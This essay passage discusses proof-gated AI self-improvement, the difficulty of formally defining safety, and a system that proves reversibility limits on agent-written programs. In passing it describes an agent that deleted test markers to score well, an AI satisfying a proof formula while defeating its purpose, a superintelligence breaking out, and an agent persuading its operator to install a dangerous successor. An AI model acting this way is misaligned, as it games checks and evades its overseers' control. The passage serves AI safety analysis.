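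Löb's theorem doesn't block this plan. The AI doesn't have to prove that Lean is sound, because the developers assume it once for all the changes. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky described a similar arrangement, in which nobody needs to care what produces the proofs as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out and destroy the rest of the system. The AI could also install a faster checker. It would only need to prove that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, which doesn't require proving that whatever the checkers accept is true.

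When proofs take little work to find, a proof gate could also accept many good changes that once took too much work to verify. This partly answers the old complaint that such a gate would reject too many good changes, though it would still miss some.

Deciding what to prove is harder. Developers can state exactly what it means for a program to stay out of certain files or to record every tool call, but no one has a comparable definition of a safe network. To turn "This model will not deceive its users" into a formula, someone would have to say which patterns among billions of weights, or which outputs in every possible conversation, count as deception. Lean can check a proof about a network's weights, but not whether the formula captures what people mean by honesty. A poor formula also becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at finding proofs, because the AI can find more changes that satisfy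 the formula but defeat its purpose. Similarly, the agent that deleted the markers got a good test score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

*L3M* (2026) shows how much can be proved without a definition of safety. It describes a system for running agents that extend and improve themselves. The proofs cover the programs that the language model writes, not the model. Each program has limits on how it may affect files, code repositories and other processes, and the same limits apply to any agents it delegates work to. A theorem excludes tools that are declared more reversible than they are. People review only the actions that the system can't safely undo. The design doesn't aim for a single theorem about the whole system.

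The emphasis on undoing actions suits the argument from accumulating risks, in which only irreversible failures count. If a proof shows that people can undo whatever a program does, the program adds little to the per-step failure probability, even if nobody can prove that the model's judgment is good. But such proofs cover only effects the system can track. An agent that persuades its operator to install a dangerous successor may never break a rule about files or processes, because the operator takes the irreversible step.
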